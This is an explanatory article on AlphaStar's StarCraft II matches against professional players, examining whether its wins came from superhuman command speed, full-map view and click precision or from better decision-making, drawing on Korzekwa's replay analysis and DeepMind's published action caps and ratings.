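# Comparing AlphaStar with human StarCraft II players, and what it teaches about judging AI milestones

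## The AlphaStar matches and the dispute over them

AlphaStar is a program built by DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence company, to play the strategy video game StarCraft II. In December 2018 it won all ten of its games against two professional players, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). No program had beaten professionals at the game before. After DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, players and researchers argued over what had decided the games. AlphaStar might have made better decisions than its opponents, but it might also have won by giving commands faster and more precisely than a human hand can, while seeing more of the game than a human player's screen shows. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, tried to settle the question from recordings of the games, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa,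 2019) describes how it proved harder to answer than it looked.

### The game

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game published by Blizzard Entertainment. It is usually played competitively one against one, on a single map. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings and need different strategies, so most professionals specialise in one. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the *Nature* paper by DeepMind's team on the later AlphaStar, describes how a game works. A player begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources used for more workers, new buildings, better technology and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games last about ten minutes on average, although a few last an hour.

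The economy and the army compete for the same resources. A player who spends early on workers will have a larger income a few minutes later but fewer soldiers until then, and an opponent who attacks then may win the game. If the attack meets a good defence, the attacker gains nothing and has fallen behind in income. So no strategy beats all others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Players call managing the economy and production "macro", and controlling individual units in battle "micro".

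The game is also hard because players see only the parts of the map within sight of their own units and buildings. They have to send out scouts and guess at the rest. Both players also act continuously instead of taking turns, so a player who focuses entirely on a battle for twenty seconds may find that their base has produced nothing in that time. There can be 200 units on the field at once. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who works on StarCraft programs, told Smithsonian Magazine that the game is "almost like playing chess while playing soccer".

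Hand speed matters because people give all these orders with a mouse and keyboard, on a screen that shows only part of the map. A unit in StarCraft II fights at full strength until it dies, so a player who pulls back a badly damaged soldier and lets a fresh one take the enemy's fire keeps the firepower of both. This takes a couple of commands for one soldier, but no one can do it for twenty in a fight that lasts a few seconds. Korzekwa notes that a player with the smaller army can often win through better control, and that simple programs have for years controlled dozens of units one by one in ways no human can copy. Those programs could not beat a highly skilled player over a whole game, but they showed how much speed helps in a fight.

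The usual measure of a player's speed is the number of commands they issue per minute, called actions per minute (APM). Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that professionals make more than 300. The game rewards rapid clicking, which the article describes as a difficulty for AI research because a computer that clicks at superhuman speed might beat people without making better decisions.

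### The program and its matches

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement of 24 January, explains how the team made the program. AlphaStar is a neural network that received a list of the visible units and their properties directly from the game and sent commands straight back, without using a screen, mouse or keyboard. The network first learned to imitate human players from a large collection of anonymised games that Blizzard had released. That alone produced an agent (a trained version of the program) that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. DeepMind then set up a league in which agents played one another for 14 days, each adjusting its play according to whether it won or lost. The team kept adding new competitors, copied from existing ones, and kept frozen versions of the old ones as opponents so that agents would not forget how to beat earlier strategies.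 It also gave agents different aims, such as beating a particular rival or winning while building more of a certain unit. Some agents played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft II.

"AlphaStar" was therefore a family of players, and by Korzekwa's count the professionals TLO and MaNa faced 11 of them in their 11 games. The agents had different styles. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft community site TL.net, describes one that massed Disruptors, a slow and very destructive unit, and others that relied on large groups of Stalkers, which can teleport a short distance. The opponent changed between games, so a professional who lost one game had learned much less that would help in the next than he would have in a match against another person.

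The project had moved quickly. Blizzard and DeepMind announced it in November 2016 and released tools for connecting AI programs to the game in August 2017. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals et al., 2017), the paper that introduced those tools, reported that its agents could not make significant progress when trained on the full game. As late as 3 November 2018, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, showed an audience that AlphaStar could beat the hardest built-in opponent, but said it was too early for people to play against it.

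Less than six weeks later, on 12 December 2018, AlphaStar beat TLO 5-0. DeepMind had trained its agents only for Protoss against Protoss on one map, so TLO, a Zerg player, had to play Protoss. DeepMind rated his Protoss at Grandmaster level, the top league, which is limited to the best 200 players in a region. He was therefore a very strong opponent, but not a professional at his best. On 19 December, after another week of training, AlphaStar also beat MaNa 5-0. MaNa was a harder test because he specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, puts him at what seems to have been 13th place in the 2018 championship circuit across all races.

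DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast MaNa played and won one more game, against a new agent that had to move a camera around the map as people do. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, reported the day as one human win in eleven games and quoted a message in which TLO defended his team-mate against viewers who thought he had played badly. TLO wrote that it was very difficult to play an opponent so unlike a human without earlier experience of it. The players' unfamiliarity with AlphaStar may also explain part of its advantage in the ten games they lost, separately from its speed or strategy.

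The next test ran on the ladder, the game's official online ranking system, which pairs players of similar skill. On 10 July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play there anonymously. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* told European players that they could opt in, that they would not know which games were against the program, and that a loss would count against their rating as usual. AlphaStar would now play all three races, with a camera-like view and stricter caps on its actions than in January. Scientific American reports that after 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and DeepMind began to switch accounts to keep the trial blind.

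Korzekwa published his post on 17 September 2019, before the results of the ladder games came out. On 30 October, Vinyals and colleagues reported in *Nature* that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level with all three races.

### What the two sides claimed

The dispute began with DeepMind's January announcement, which reported the scores and also explained why AlphaStar had won. DeepMind attributed the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than to click rate, reaction time or the program's direct access to the game. It gave three reasons. AlphaStar had issued fewer commands per minute on average than either professional, its average delay between seeing something and acting on it was no shorter than a person's might be, and a version that had to use a camera was almost as strong in DeepMind's internal rankings.

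Many people who watched the games did not believe DeepMind's account. TL.net repeated the company's figures in its report but also wrote that some of AlphaStar's manoeuvres resembled those of bots with inhuman speed. Readers who replied to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* were blunter. Several pointed to a game in which AlphaStar controlled Stalkers in three places at once and beat an army of Immortals, which normally destroy Stalkers. One wrote that the AI was playing a different game. Another would have been impressed only by a program that controlled its units poorly and still won on strategy. Others thought AlphaStar's decisions were far better than any earlier bot's, though not yet as good as a professional's.

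The most detailed criticism came from Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose analysis Boing Boing summarised. He argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had failed to hold it to human physical limits and most likely knew this. He suspected that the imitation stage was the cause. Human players often spam click, repeating commands that change nothing in the game. An agent that had learned this habit would waste many of its permitted actions, so DeepMind would have had to set the limit high. In a battle, the agent could then use all of those actions for useful commands.

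This is a guess about DeepMind's motives, and a reader pointed out a weakness in it in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Spam clicks do nothing, so to the extent that AlphaStar was spamming, its high counts overstated its speed and the games were fairer than they seemed. The charge holds only if the agent stopped spamming when it mattered. Another participant defended DeepMind more broadly, arguing that speed could not be the whole explanation because earlier StarCraft programs had played with no speed limit and had never come near professional level. That seems right, but a program may need sound strategy to reach the decisive battle on level terms and still need superhuman speed to win it.

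DeepMind later accepted part of the criticism. On 29 January, five days after the announcement, it added a note that AlphaStar's rate of effective actions during bursts was sometimes higher than that of both players. In the *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that the December version had been "less restricted in how often it could act" than the one on the ladder. Neither statement concedes that speed won the games, but they do show that the whole-game averages behind the January claim were the wrong figures to look at.

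### Korzekwa's attempt to settle it

Korzekwa wanted to know whether AlphaStar had won mainly through superhuman speed and accuracy or by playing better in other ways. The distinction mattered to him because computers were already known to do many things faster than people, so a win through better decisions would reveal much more that was new about AI than a win through speed. Before starting, he informally surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group, and got 20 usable answers. Nearly all the respondents thought that AlphaStar had given commands faster and more accurately than humans and that this had mattered to the outcome. They also ranked its view of the whole map as important, and he chose to study speed and the camera.

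He expected the work to be very easy. He thought people disagreed because nobody had analysed the games carefully, and the material for doing so was publicly available. DeepMind had released replay files of all 11 games, and many replays of professional tournament games are available online.

A replay file lists the commands each player gave during a game. When someone opens the file, StarCraft II carries out the same commands again, reproducing the match. Free software can also read the list directly, count the commands in every five seconds, and graph each player's APM. Researchers therefore have a record of everything both sides did and what resulted, in the same format for human and machine. Few comparisons between people and AI offer anything close to that. Korzekwa contrasts StarCraft with driving, which has no simple condition for winning, and writing novels, which has no clear measure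 of quality.

Korzekwa could count commands easily, but he could not say with any confidence which ones to count. An order to attack one particular enemy soldier takes aim and timing. An order to train new units matters just as much to the game but needs no precision, and a player can give it dozens of times by holding down a key. A spam click takes no skill and has no effect. The software counts all of these as actions, and professionals mix them within seconds, often in the middle of a fight. To compare AlphaStar's speed in battle with a human's, Korzekwa had to watch and use his own judgment to sort the actions, and he says he is no expert on the game.

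He sided with the critics, with reservations, concluding that AlphaStar probably won through speed but that the question was harder to answer definitively than many of them suggested. He thought a few more months of study and software of his own would have brought him closer to an answer, though some doubt would have remained about what human performance actually is.

That doubt extends beyond how to sort clicks. In a reply to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, one player disputed that hand speed limits human players. The player argued that people can click on predetermined spots fast enough to control single units, and that working out what to do is what slows them down in a real game. If so, a good part of AlphaStar's speed came from deciding faster, and both camps misplaced the line between acting faster and deciding better.

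DeepMind's researchers also had to decide what was fair when they chose limits for the ladder games. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between humans and computers, so they worked out the conditions with professional players and Blizzard's staff. They printed the approval of one professional, TLO, who was by then a member of the team and a co-author of the paper. He found that the new version had excellent control but did not feel superhuman, and that it felt very different from the one in January.

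## How fast AlphaStar acted compared with professional players

DeepMind's argument about speed relied on averages. For the December matches, it reported a mean of 277 actions per minute (APM) for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, so AlphaStar had the lowest average of the three.

TLO's average APM is the most clearly misleading figure, because it reflects his keyboard setup as well as the speed of his hands. DeepMind explained in a note of 29 January that he used rapid-fire hot-keys, which repeat a command for as long as the player holds the key down. The game counts every repeat as an action. Korzekwa notes that on a computer with altered settings, a held key can repeat more than 100 times a second, or more than 6,000 APM. TLO also used key bindings that take units out of one control group and add them to another. A control group is a set of units or buildings that a player can select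 by pressing a single assigned key.

### Averages and peaks in a single game

Korzekwa measured an average of 270 actions per minute (APM) for MaNa and 180 for AlphaStar in their second game. Their highest rates over five seconds were 615 and 495 APM, or about 51 and 41 actions. MaNa was faster on both measures, which seems to support DeepMind. Korzekwa then looked at what each player was doing in those five seconds.

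MaNa acted fastest early on, in a slow part of the game. He was switching between the control groups for his workers and his main building, mostly without giving new orders to either. Korzekwa did not know why, but guessed that MaNa might have been warming up his fingers or watching two things at once. AlphaStar acted fastest near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base in a tight group, concentrated fire on his most vulnerable units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and then attacked his workers. It also gave a few orders at its own base to keep production going.

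Korzekwa tested the effect of useless commands on his own play by adding a lot of spam clicking and needless switching between control groups to a game against the built-in opponent. Compared with a game from earlier the same day, his average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he thought the two games had gone about equally well. He compared only one game of each kind, calls himself not very good, and did not keep the spam going in battle. The test shows that APM can more than double with no gain in play, but not how much of a professional's APM is padding.

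A whole-game average is also a weak measure because it gives a quiet minute the same weight as a decisive one. Along with each action, AlphaStar chose how long to wait before the next. Korzekwa had the impression that it saved much of its action allowance for battles where the extra actions would help. A program that plays this way can have a low average and still be very fast in the few seconds that decide the game.

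### Korzekwa's count of combat speed

The fair comparison is therefore between combat peaks, meaning each player's highest action rate over five seconds spent mainly fighting. Nobody had a figure for professionals, so Korzekwa set out to get one. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast, then searched an online archive for tournament games with at least one of them and found 51 replays. He kept 15, because some were too old for the current version of the game to open, and he dropped others because they repeated players, match-ups or maps, or because he had enough data.

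For each player in each game, he used replay-reading software to find the three highest peaks in five-second windows. He then watched the replay and noted whether the player was mainly fighting at those moments. He recorded two to four more windows per player in which fighting was the main activity. He also took about ten peaks from each of the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa.

Outside combat, the professionals often reached about 550 to 600 APM. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. During all of the highest combat peaks, the player was also spam clicking or giving economy orders, so it was hard to tell how many of the actions were part of the fighting. Setting aside the spam clicks and economy orders, Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat. One player won a game with a combat peak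 of only 215, although Korzekwa may have missed a higher peak in that game.

A burst by Serral, a leading Zerg player, shows the reason for the gap between 600 and 350. Just after two battles, he kept up 600 APM for ten seconds while tidying up his base. About a third of those 100 actions came from holding down a key to turn a group of larvae into soldiers, which needs no aim.

AlphaStar's APM peaked in combat, reaching just under 500 even in its slowest game. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of fighting, and six in which it stayed above 500 for longer than that. He saw no spam clicking or control-group switching in these bursts. But Oriol Vinyals, answering players' questions online the day after the January broadcast, said the agents had picked up spammy habits from human games and often repeated move orders. If so, some of the 500 APM was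 also redundant. Discounting those actions would probably not close the gap with the human players, since DeepMind conceded in its own note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions, which exclude repeated or pointless commands, were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa lists several ways in which his numbers could be wrong:

- His sample depended on a small number of Reddit users and friends, who may have overlooked faster players.
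- He decided by eye whether a player was mainly fighting.
- The software seemed to place events a few seconds away from where they happened, which matters when the windows are only five seconds long.
- Five seconds was a somewhat arbitrary choice, taken from what some players already used.
- The software leaves out some actions, such as camera movements, and he did not check its code for other omissions.

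The timing error and the judgment by eye are the most serious, because together they could put a burst of production orders into a "combat" window or leave out a burst of fighting. He does not list another problem, which is that he could easily have missed some of the professionals' fastest fighting. A search for the highest peaks would catch AlphaStar's, because its fastest moments were battles. The professionals' fastest moments were mostly something else, so their combat figures depended more on windows he picked by hand. Still, the error would have to be large for a typical human combat peak to be 500 rather than 350.

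The effect of AlphaStar's speed on the result is less certain. Korzekwa describes just under 500 APM as the smallest rate AlphaStar "needed" to win, but he measured only the rate it used. Nobody replayed those games with AlphaStar limited to 350 APM, and it may have won some of them while acting faster than it had to. The human who won at 215 APM was playing another human with similar physical limits, so that win doesn't show whether AlphaStar could have won at a lower speed. The evidence does support Korzekwa's more careful conclusion that the speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

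### The two caps

AlphaStar was not free to act as fast as it liked in December. Vinyals gave the limits in the same online session, and said that DeepMind had taken them from human statistics after consulting TLO and Blizzard. The system ignored any action beyond them. Converted from rates into numbers of actions, they look like this:

| Window | Limit in APM | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
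| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The four limits didn't require an agent to spread its actions out within a window. It could use its five-second allowance of 50 actions in a single second, a momentary rate of 3,000 APM, and then do nothing for four seconds. In practice this would probably have taken a little longer, because the game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, or about 22 a second, and an agent giving one order per step would need just over two seconds to give 50. An agent could also fight at the full 600 APM for ten seconds before the 15-second limit stopped it, and many fights in StarCraft II are over by then.

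The limits applied to agent actions, meaning commands as DeepMind's software counts them. The game's own display counts some commands more than once, so viewers saw figures above 1,000 APM while the agent was within its limit of 600. This confused even careful observers. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, a machine-learning researcher's blog post from soon after the matches, suggested tightening the restrictions by capping bursts at 700 APM, which on paper was looser than DeepMind's existing cap.

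DeepMind's figure of 600 is also about what Korzekwa found for professionals outside combat. Vinyals did not say that the human statistics separated combat from the rest of the game. If they did not, the cap allowed AlphaStar to fight at a speed that people reach by tapping keys in their base.

DeepMind replaced these rules for the ladder games. Vinyals and colleagues report a limit of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, less than half the earlier 50. That is 264 a minute, within the range of 200 to 350 that Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. The comparison is approximate because repeated commands do not count towards the 22, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that converting between agent actions and the game's APM is not straightforward. Peaks were also lower in the ladder replays Korzekwa looked at, which came from players who believed they had met AlphaStar. The highest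 he saw were 380 APM, none of them in combat, though he had not studied these games as closely as the earlier ones.

DeepMind also published action rates from the ladder for AlphaStar and for human players. Vinyals and colleagues give them both as plain APM and as effective actions per minute (EPM), using the game's own counts:

| Race | AlphaStar, mean APM | Humans, mean APM | AlphaStar, mean EPM | Humans, mean EPM |
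|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 |

The slower version of AlphaStar that played on the ladder had a lower average APM than human players with every race, but a slightly higher average EPM. The comparison reverses because EPM excludes ineffective commands, which made up roughly a third of the humans' actions and between 8% and 19% of AlphaStar's.

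The paper puts more weight on peaks, where AlphaStar stayed well below humans even in effective actions. Its highest rate with Protoss was 587 EPM, against 1,814 for humans. But the highest human rate with Zerg was 4,166 EPM, or 69 effective actions a second, which only a held-down key can plausibly produce. The filter for effective actions removes only commands that do nothing, so it still counts those that have an effect but take no effort. It also does not separate battles from the rest of the game. DeepMind's comparison of peaks on the ladder therefore has the same flaw as its comparison of averages in January, although the tighter cap makes the flaw matter less.

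### Did a faster agent play better?

DeepMind came closest to testing directly what speed was worth when it trained agents under different caps and rated them. The ratings are on the Elo scale, which chess also uses and which turns a difference in points into a chance of winning. Vinyals and colleagues set the caps as percentages of the ladder limit:

| Cap | Non-duplicate actions per 5 seconds | Elo rating |
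|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 1,392 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Agents with no cap were rated 148 points below agents with the ladder cap, which means that the capped agent would win roughly six games in ten. The paper calls this unexpected and suggests that a very fast agent may refine its control of units instead of learning a wider range of strategies. Halving the ladder cap lowered the rating by only four points, and the rating did not fall clearly until the cap was a quarter of the ladder's or lower.

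A cap of 44 actions, close to the 50 of the December games, produced a weaker agent than a cap of 11, which is below the combat peak of 215 APM reached by the professional who won. This suggests that speed was not the only reason AlphaStar was strong.

But the setup was much simpler than AlphaStar's full training. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, training was shorter, and DeepMind left out the specialised opponents used in the full league to expose an agent's weaknesses. With longer training, the fast agents might have learned the strategies they lacked. Their opponents were also other versions of AlphaStar, which, unlike MaNa, could respond with fast control of their own. Speed may therefore help a great deal against a person even if it doesn't help against another program. DeepMind did not publish a test of the caps against people.

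The test fits the prediction in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that a tighter cap would spoil AlphaStar's existing strategies, but that with enough time the training would find others that worked. Speed may therefore have determined which strategies AlphaStar used in December, such as massing Stalkers, without being necessary for playing well. Acting too slowly has a drawback, though, as Vinyals said that early agents trained at very low APM did not control their units individually in battle at all.

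### Four explanations

In the online session with DeepMind's team, a participant asked MaNa whether AlphaStar had won through decisions or mechanics, the players' word for speed and control. He chose mechanics. He said AlphaStar had won every game in which the two armies were of similar size, and that few moments had needed a crucial decision. He thought its worst habit was refusing to move on from basic units to more advanced ones. DeepMind's announcement had credited the wins to decisions and quoted him praising AlphaStar's advanced moves and variety of strategies. His two statements are compatible, because a player can admire an opponent's strategies and still think he lost to better mechanics. His answer deserves weight because he played the games, but it does not separate speed from other parts of good control, such as choosing the right target.

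Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose explanation Boing Boing summarised, argued that AlphaStar's agents had learned spam clicking by imitating human players, and that this had forced DeepMind to set a loose cap on their actions. Vinyals confirmed that imitation had made the agents spammy, but the claim that this required a loose cap is harder to support. One reader objected that DeepMind could have deleted the useless clicks from the human games before training, or given the agent a tiny penalty for each click.

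The later cap offers some indirect evidence. It counts only non-duplicate actions, so an agent can repeat an order without using up its allowance, which suits a program that spams. Vinyals and colleagues also found that this cap did not weaken the agent trained only by imitation, which should have had the worst spamming habit. So by the autumn of 2019, an agent that spammed no longer needed a loose cap. We can only guess whether spamming was why DeepMind had set a loose one the year before.

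A former semi-professional player who had also worked on a machine-learning paper about StarCraft II told Korzekwa that thinking, not hand speed, holds people back. In this player's account, a beginner needs seconds to find the next move, while a professional with years of practice needs milliseconds. MaNa's idle key switching supports the point about hand speed, since it shows that his fingers can move much faster than they do in battle. The player compared the matches to speed chess against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, where a human loses because the program finds better moves faster, not because it moves the pieces faster. An AI with a mouse, a keyboard and human-like hands would make largely the same "inhuman" moves.

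The argument is good, but the example of MaNa is weaker evidence than it seems, because alternating between two keys is a different physical task from pointing a mouse at one small moving soldier after another. Slow aiming and slow thinking would both bring a professional down from 600 APM to 350 when a fight starts, so we can't tell from Korzekwa's figures which is responsible. The two may not even be separable. Another reader pointed out that a player in a Stalker battle has to see which unit is in danger before pulling it back, so every click involves a decision. Even if the semi-professional player is right, AlphaStar's thinking in battle was mostly fast and local, and the player conceded that it might not show the long-term planning researchers hoped to see.

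Another critic told Korzekwa that everyone had known from the start that speed would be a problem. Korzekwa replied that most people in the discussion had seemed to think the fix was easy, and that setting the APM limit to the right number and adding some misclicks and a reaction time would be enough. Trying to find that number convinced him that no single number works, and that it takes at least two or three parameters just to approximate human speed. Judging from his data, these might be a low limit for aimed commands in a fight, a much higher one for production orders, and a separate rule for repeated keys. DeepMind's December cap had four numbers, but they all limited the same total. The ladder cap treats repeated commands separately, but it still counts an order to train a worker the same as an order to save a dying Stalker.

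## Reaction time, the camera and the precision of commands

Korzekwa measured how many commands each player gave, but not how quickly they reacted to events. Two players with the same peak command rate in combat may still react at different speeds. One might start pulling damaged soldiers back a tenth of a second after the first shot, and the other after half a second. They may also differ in how much of the map they see and how often their clicks land where they aimed. There is less evidence on these differences than on command rates, and most of it comes from DeepMind.

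### Reaction time

In January, DeepMind gave AlphaStar's average delay between observation and action as 350 milliseconds (ms). David Silver, who led the project with Oriol Vinyals, broke the figure down in DeepMind's online session with players:

- about 250 ms between one look at the game and the next
- about 50 ms for the network to compute an action
- about 50 ms to carry the observation from the game to the program and the action back

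The 250 ms average is unlike a human delay because AlphaStar chose how long to wait before each observation. It could observe often during a battle and rarely in a quiet stretch, and the average would not show the difference.

For example, suppose an agent looks at the game every 250 ms. It notices an event that happens at a random moment after 0 to 250 ms, or 125 ms on average. Now suppose the agent instead repeats a cycle of three 50 ms waits and one 850 ms wait. The average interval is still 250 ms, but the long wait takes up 85% of the time. A random event therefore has an 85% chance of falling in the long wait, where it goes unnoticed for 425 ms on average, and a 15% chance of falling in a short one, where the average is 25 ms. The agent now takes 0.85 × 425 + 0.15 × 25 = 365 ms on average to notice a random event.

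Unequal waits thus make the agent slower to notice something that happens at a random time. But events that need a fast response mostly happen in battles, where an agent can learn to use its short waits. In the example, it would notice a battle event after 25 ms and respond in 125 ms, including 100 ms for computing and communication. Silver's sum of 350 ms also counts the whole interval, although the agent usually notices an event sooner. With equal intervals, the average response would take 225 ms.

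Players in the session distrusted the average reaction time. One of them read a delay as short as 67 ms off DeepMind's graph, but reasoned that the true reaction could have taken up to 317 ms, since AlphaStar looked at the game only every quarter of a second. That reasoning is reassuring only if the intervals between looks were regular, which they were not.

Vinyals and colleagues reported the two kinds of delay separately for the version that played on the ladder. About 110 ms passed between a frame of the game and the action based on it, and the agent waited 370 ms on average between looks, sometimes several seconds. They note that these waits could make it react late to something unexpected. They did not report the waits in battle separately, so the average, like a whole-game action rate, doesn't show how the agent performed in battle.

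Other teams have added an artificial delay to their programs. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a Blade & Soul program whose designers delayed its decisions by 230 ms on average to match the reaction time of professional players. The program's aggressive version still won 11 of its 12 games against people. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in matches between people and programs, calls an enforced reaction time a popular solution and gives OpenAI as an example. But an enforced delay does not make a program as inconsistent as a person. OpenAI put the reaction time of its Dota 2 program at 250 ms, which people can match, though not every time. In a public match, the program disabled one opponent's character every time that character jumped into range.

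In principle, someone could use the AlphaStar replays to measure how fast it reacted in battle, because the game engine reproduces every shot and command at its original time. They would have to judge which event each command responded to, which is at least as hard as the click sorting that slowed Korzekwa down. Until someone does this, DeepMind's claim that fast reactions did not win the games remains untested for battles, where fast reactions would have mattered most.

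### What AlphaStar could see

In December, AlphaStar used the raw interface, a direct list of visible units with no camera to move. It could see the whole map at once except for the fog of war, the part out of sight of its own units. A human player sees one screen of the map in detail, plus a small overview map, and has to move the camera to see more.

Korzekwa points out that AlphaStar could see the whole map, so it spent none of its limited actions on looking around or on selecting units to check their condition. This view also made it easier to fight in several places at once, as it did when its Stalkers beat MaNa's Immortals. The people he surveyed rated camera control and peak action rate as the two most important of 12 possible influences on the result.

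Some units in StarCraft II can cloak, becoming nearly invisible. A person who looks closely can spot a faint shimmer where a cloaked unit is moving, but only on the part of the map on screen. Vinyals said that early agents got no information about the shimmer, and that the team later added a signal that switched on wherever a cloaked unit stood. An agent without a camera could receive that signal from anywhere its units could see. It still couldn't target the cloaked unit without a detector, but the signal immediately indicated that it needed one. A researcher who watched the December games said AlphaStar started building detectors the instant MaNa's cloaked Dark Templar came into range. A very alert professional might have done the same, so this incident doesn't show how much the signal helped.

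DeepMind had started with a camera and dropped it mainly to reduce computation. Vinyals explained that a game takes about 1,000 actions without camera moves and can take two or three times as many with them, because people move the camera constantly and the agents learned from people. Keeping the camera would have made every training game that much longer.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had a focus of attention anyway, because it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. So it moved its commands around the map about as often as they did. But when MaNa moves his camera to his base, he uses up an action and loses sight of the battle, and AlphaStar did neither when it switched. The count is therefore little help in judging whether the full view gave AlphaStar an advantage.

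David Choi, who worked on the interface at DeepMind, explains in a 2020 thesis why such choices matter for research. With no time limit, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and with a microsecond per move, it becomes a problem of writing fast programs. Similarly, StarCraft II without a camera no longer tests whether a player can decide where to look.

### Selecting units without a mouse

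A human player who wants to save one damaged Stalker in a crowd of 20 has to find it, click on it while it moves, and then click on a safe spot. To move several at once, the player drags a box around them and may catch the wrong ones. AlphaStar specified the units and the coordinates of the target. One participant in the online session thought MaNa could give the teleport order to ten groups of Stalkers just as quickly as AlphaStar, but could never pick those groups out of a large clump as precisely.

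AlphaStar also could not miss its target, whereas a person often chooses the right command and clicks on the wrong unit. Vinyals did say that some of AlphaStar's actions looked like misclicks, which it had probably picked up from the human games it imitated, but even then it carried out exactly the command it had chosen.

A limit on action rate doesn't remove this advantage, so commenters proposed adding human error to the program. The simplest proposal was to make clicks miss at random. A more realistic one made accuracy depend on the time since the previous click, so that a click after 100 ms would land somewhere in a wide area and a click after ten seconds would land exactly. Another commenter suggested Fitts's law, a standard result about human movement, which gives the time needed to hit a target as T = a + b log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Small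 and distant targets therefore take longer. The constants a and b have to be measured from real players and can't be worked out from replays, which record commands but not the path of the mouse. A full model would also need the time it takes to drag a selection box, the chance of catching the wrong unit in it, and keyboard slips.

There is no obvious point at which to stop adding human physical limits to an AI player. *Leveling the Playing Field* describes using a robotic arm on a real keyboard as the extreme position, and objects that it would distract researchers from other problems. A reader who replied to Korzekwa said that even if AlphaStar had a virtual mouse, he could still complain that human eyes cannot take in a whole screen at once.

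Another reader thought that the argument about fairness missed the purpose of the limits, which is to remove other explanations for a win. Researchers can test whether AlphaStar decides better than people by making its control clearly no better than a human's, which is easier than modelling a human hand exactly. If AlphaStar still wins, its control cannot be the reason, but a loss shows much less because the limits may have been too harsh.

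### The game MaNa won

The agent that MaNa beat in the live broadcast could see full detail only where it had placed its camera. MaNa won by repeatedly flying a transport with a few Immortals to the edge of the agent's base. Each time, the agent pulled its whole army back to deal with them, then sent it out again when the transport left. It kept building Oracles, which cannot shoot down a transport, when a single Phoenix might have ended the harassment. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army with better weapons.

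Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the camera, too little training, and flaws AlphaStar had all along. He suspects the camera and the short training mattered most.

As evidence that the camera mattered, he notes that this agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. It had to remember what was happening elsewhere, whereas the December agents could see it. A participant in the online session doubted this explanation because the transport was moving in and out of the fog of war, which hides units from an agent with or without a camera. To the participant, sending a whole army after the transport looked more like a failure to understand the situation.

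The camera agent had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December and about as long as those that played TLO. The TLO agents had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later played MaNa, but this figure probably exaggerates how much the shorter training weakened the camera agent. The TLO agents had trained in a league that was still weak, while DeepMind trained the camera agent against the existing league, so it had strong opponents from the beginning.

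The remaining possibility is that every AlphaStar agent had weaknesses that a good player could find within a few games, and that MaNa found one in his sixth. Agents learned to handle only the tactics that other agents used against them, and nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether any of those agents had tried this kind of harassment. The ladder games gave this explanation some support. In replays that players believed to be of AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it wall itself into its own base with buildings, crowd its army into dangerous bottlenecks, and stick to a failing strategy. MaNa's own account also fits, since he knew more about AlphaStar by January. He said its biggest advantage in the first five games had been his lack of information about it, which made him defend too much and neglect his economy.

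Silver said it was hard to know whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training, different opponents or something else. He also said it was hard to say "why we lose (or indeed win) any individual game". The words in brackets matter most, because DeepMind had told the public why AlphaStar won the day before he said this.

### DeepMind's inference from the camera agent

DeepMind claimed that AlphaStar won the December games by making better decisions. It based this claim partly on a camera agent whose estimated Match Making Rating (MMR), the ladder's skill score, passed 7,000 on the company's internal leaderboard. That was close to the rating of a new agent with the raw interface.

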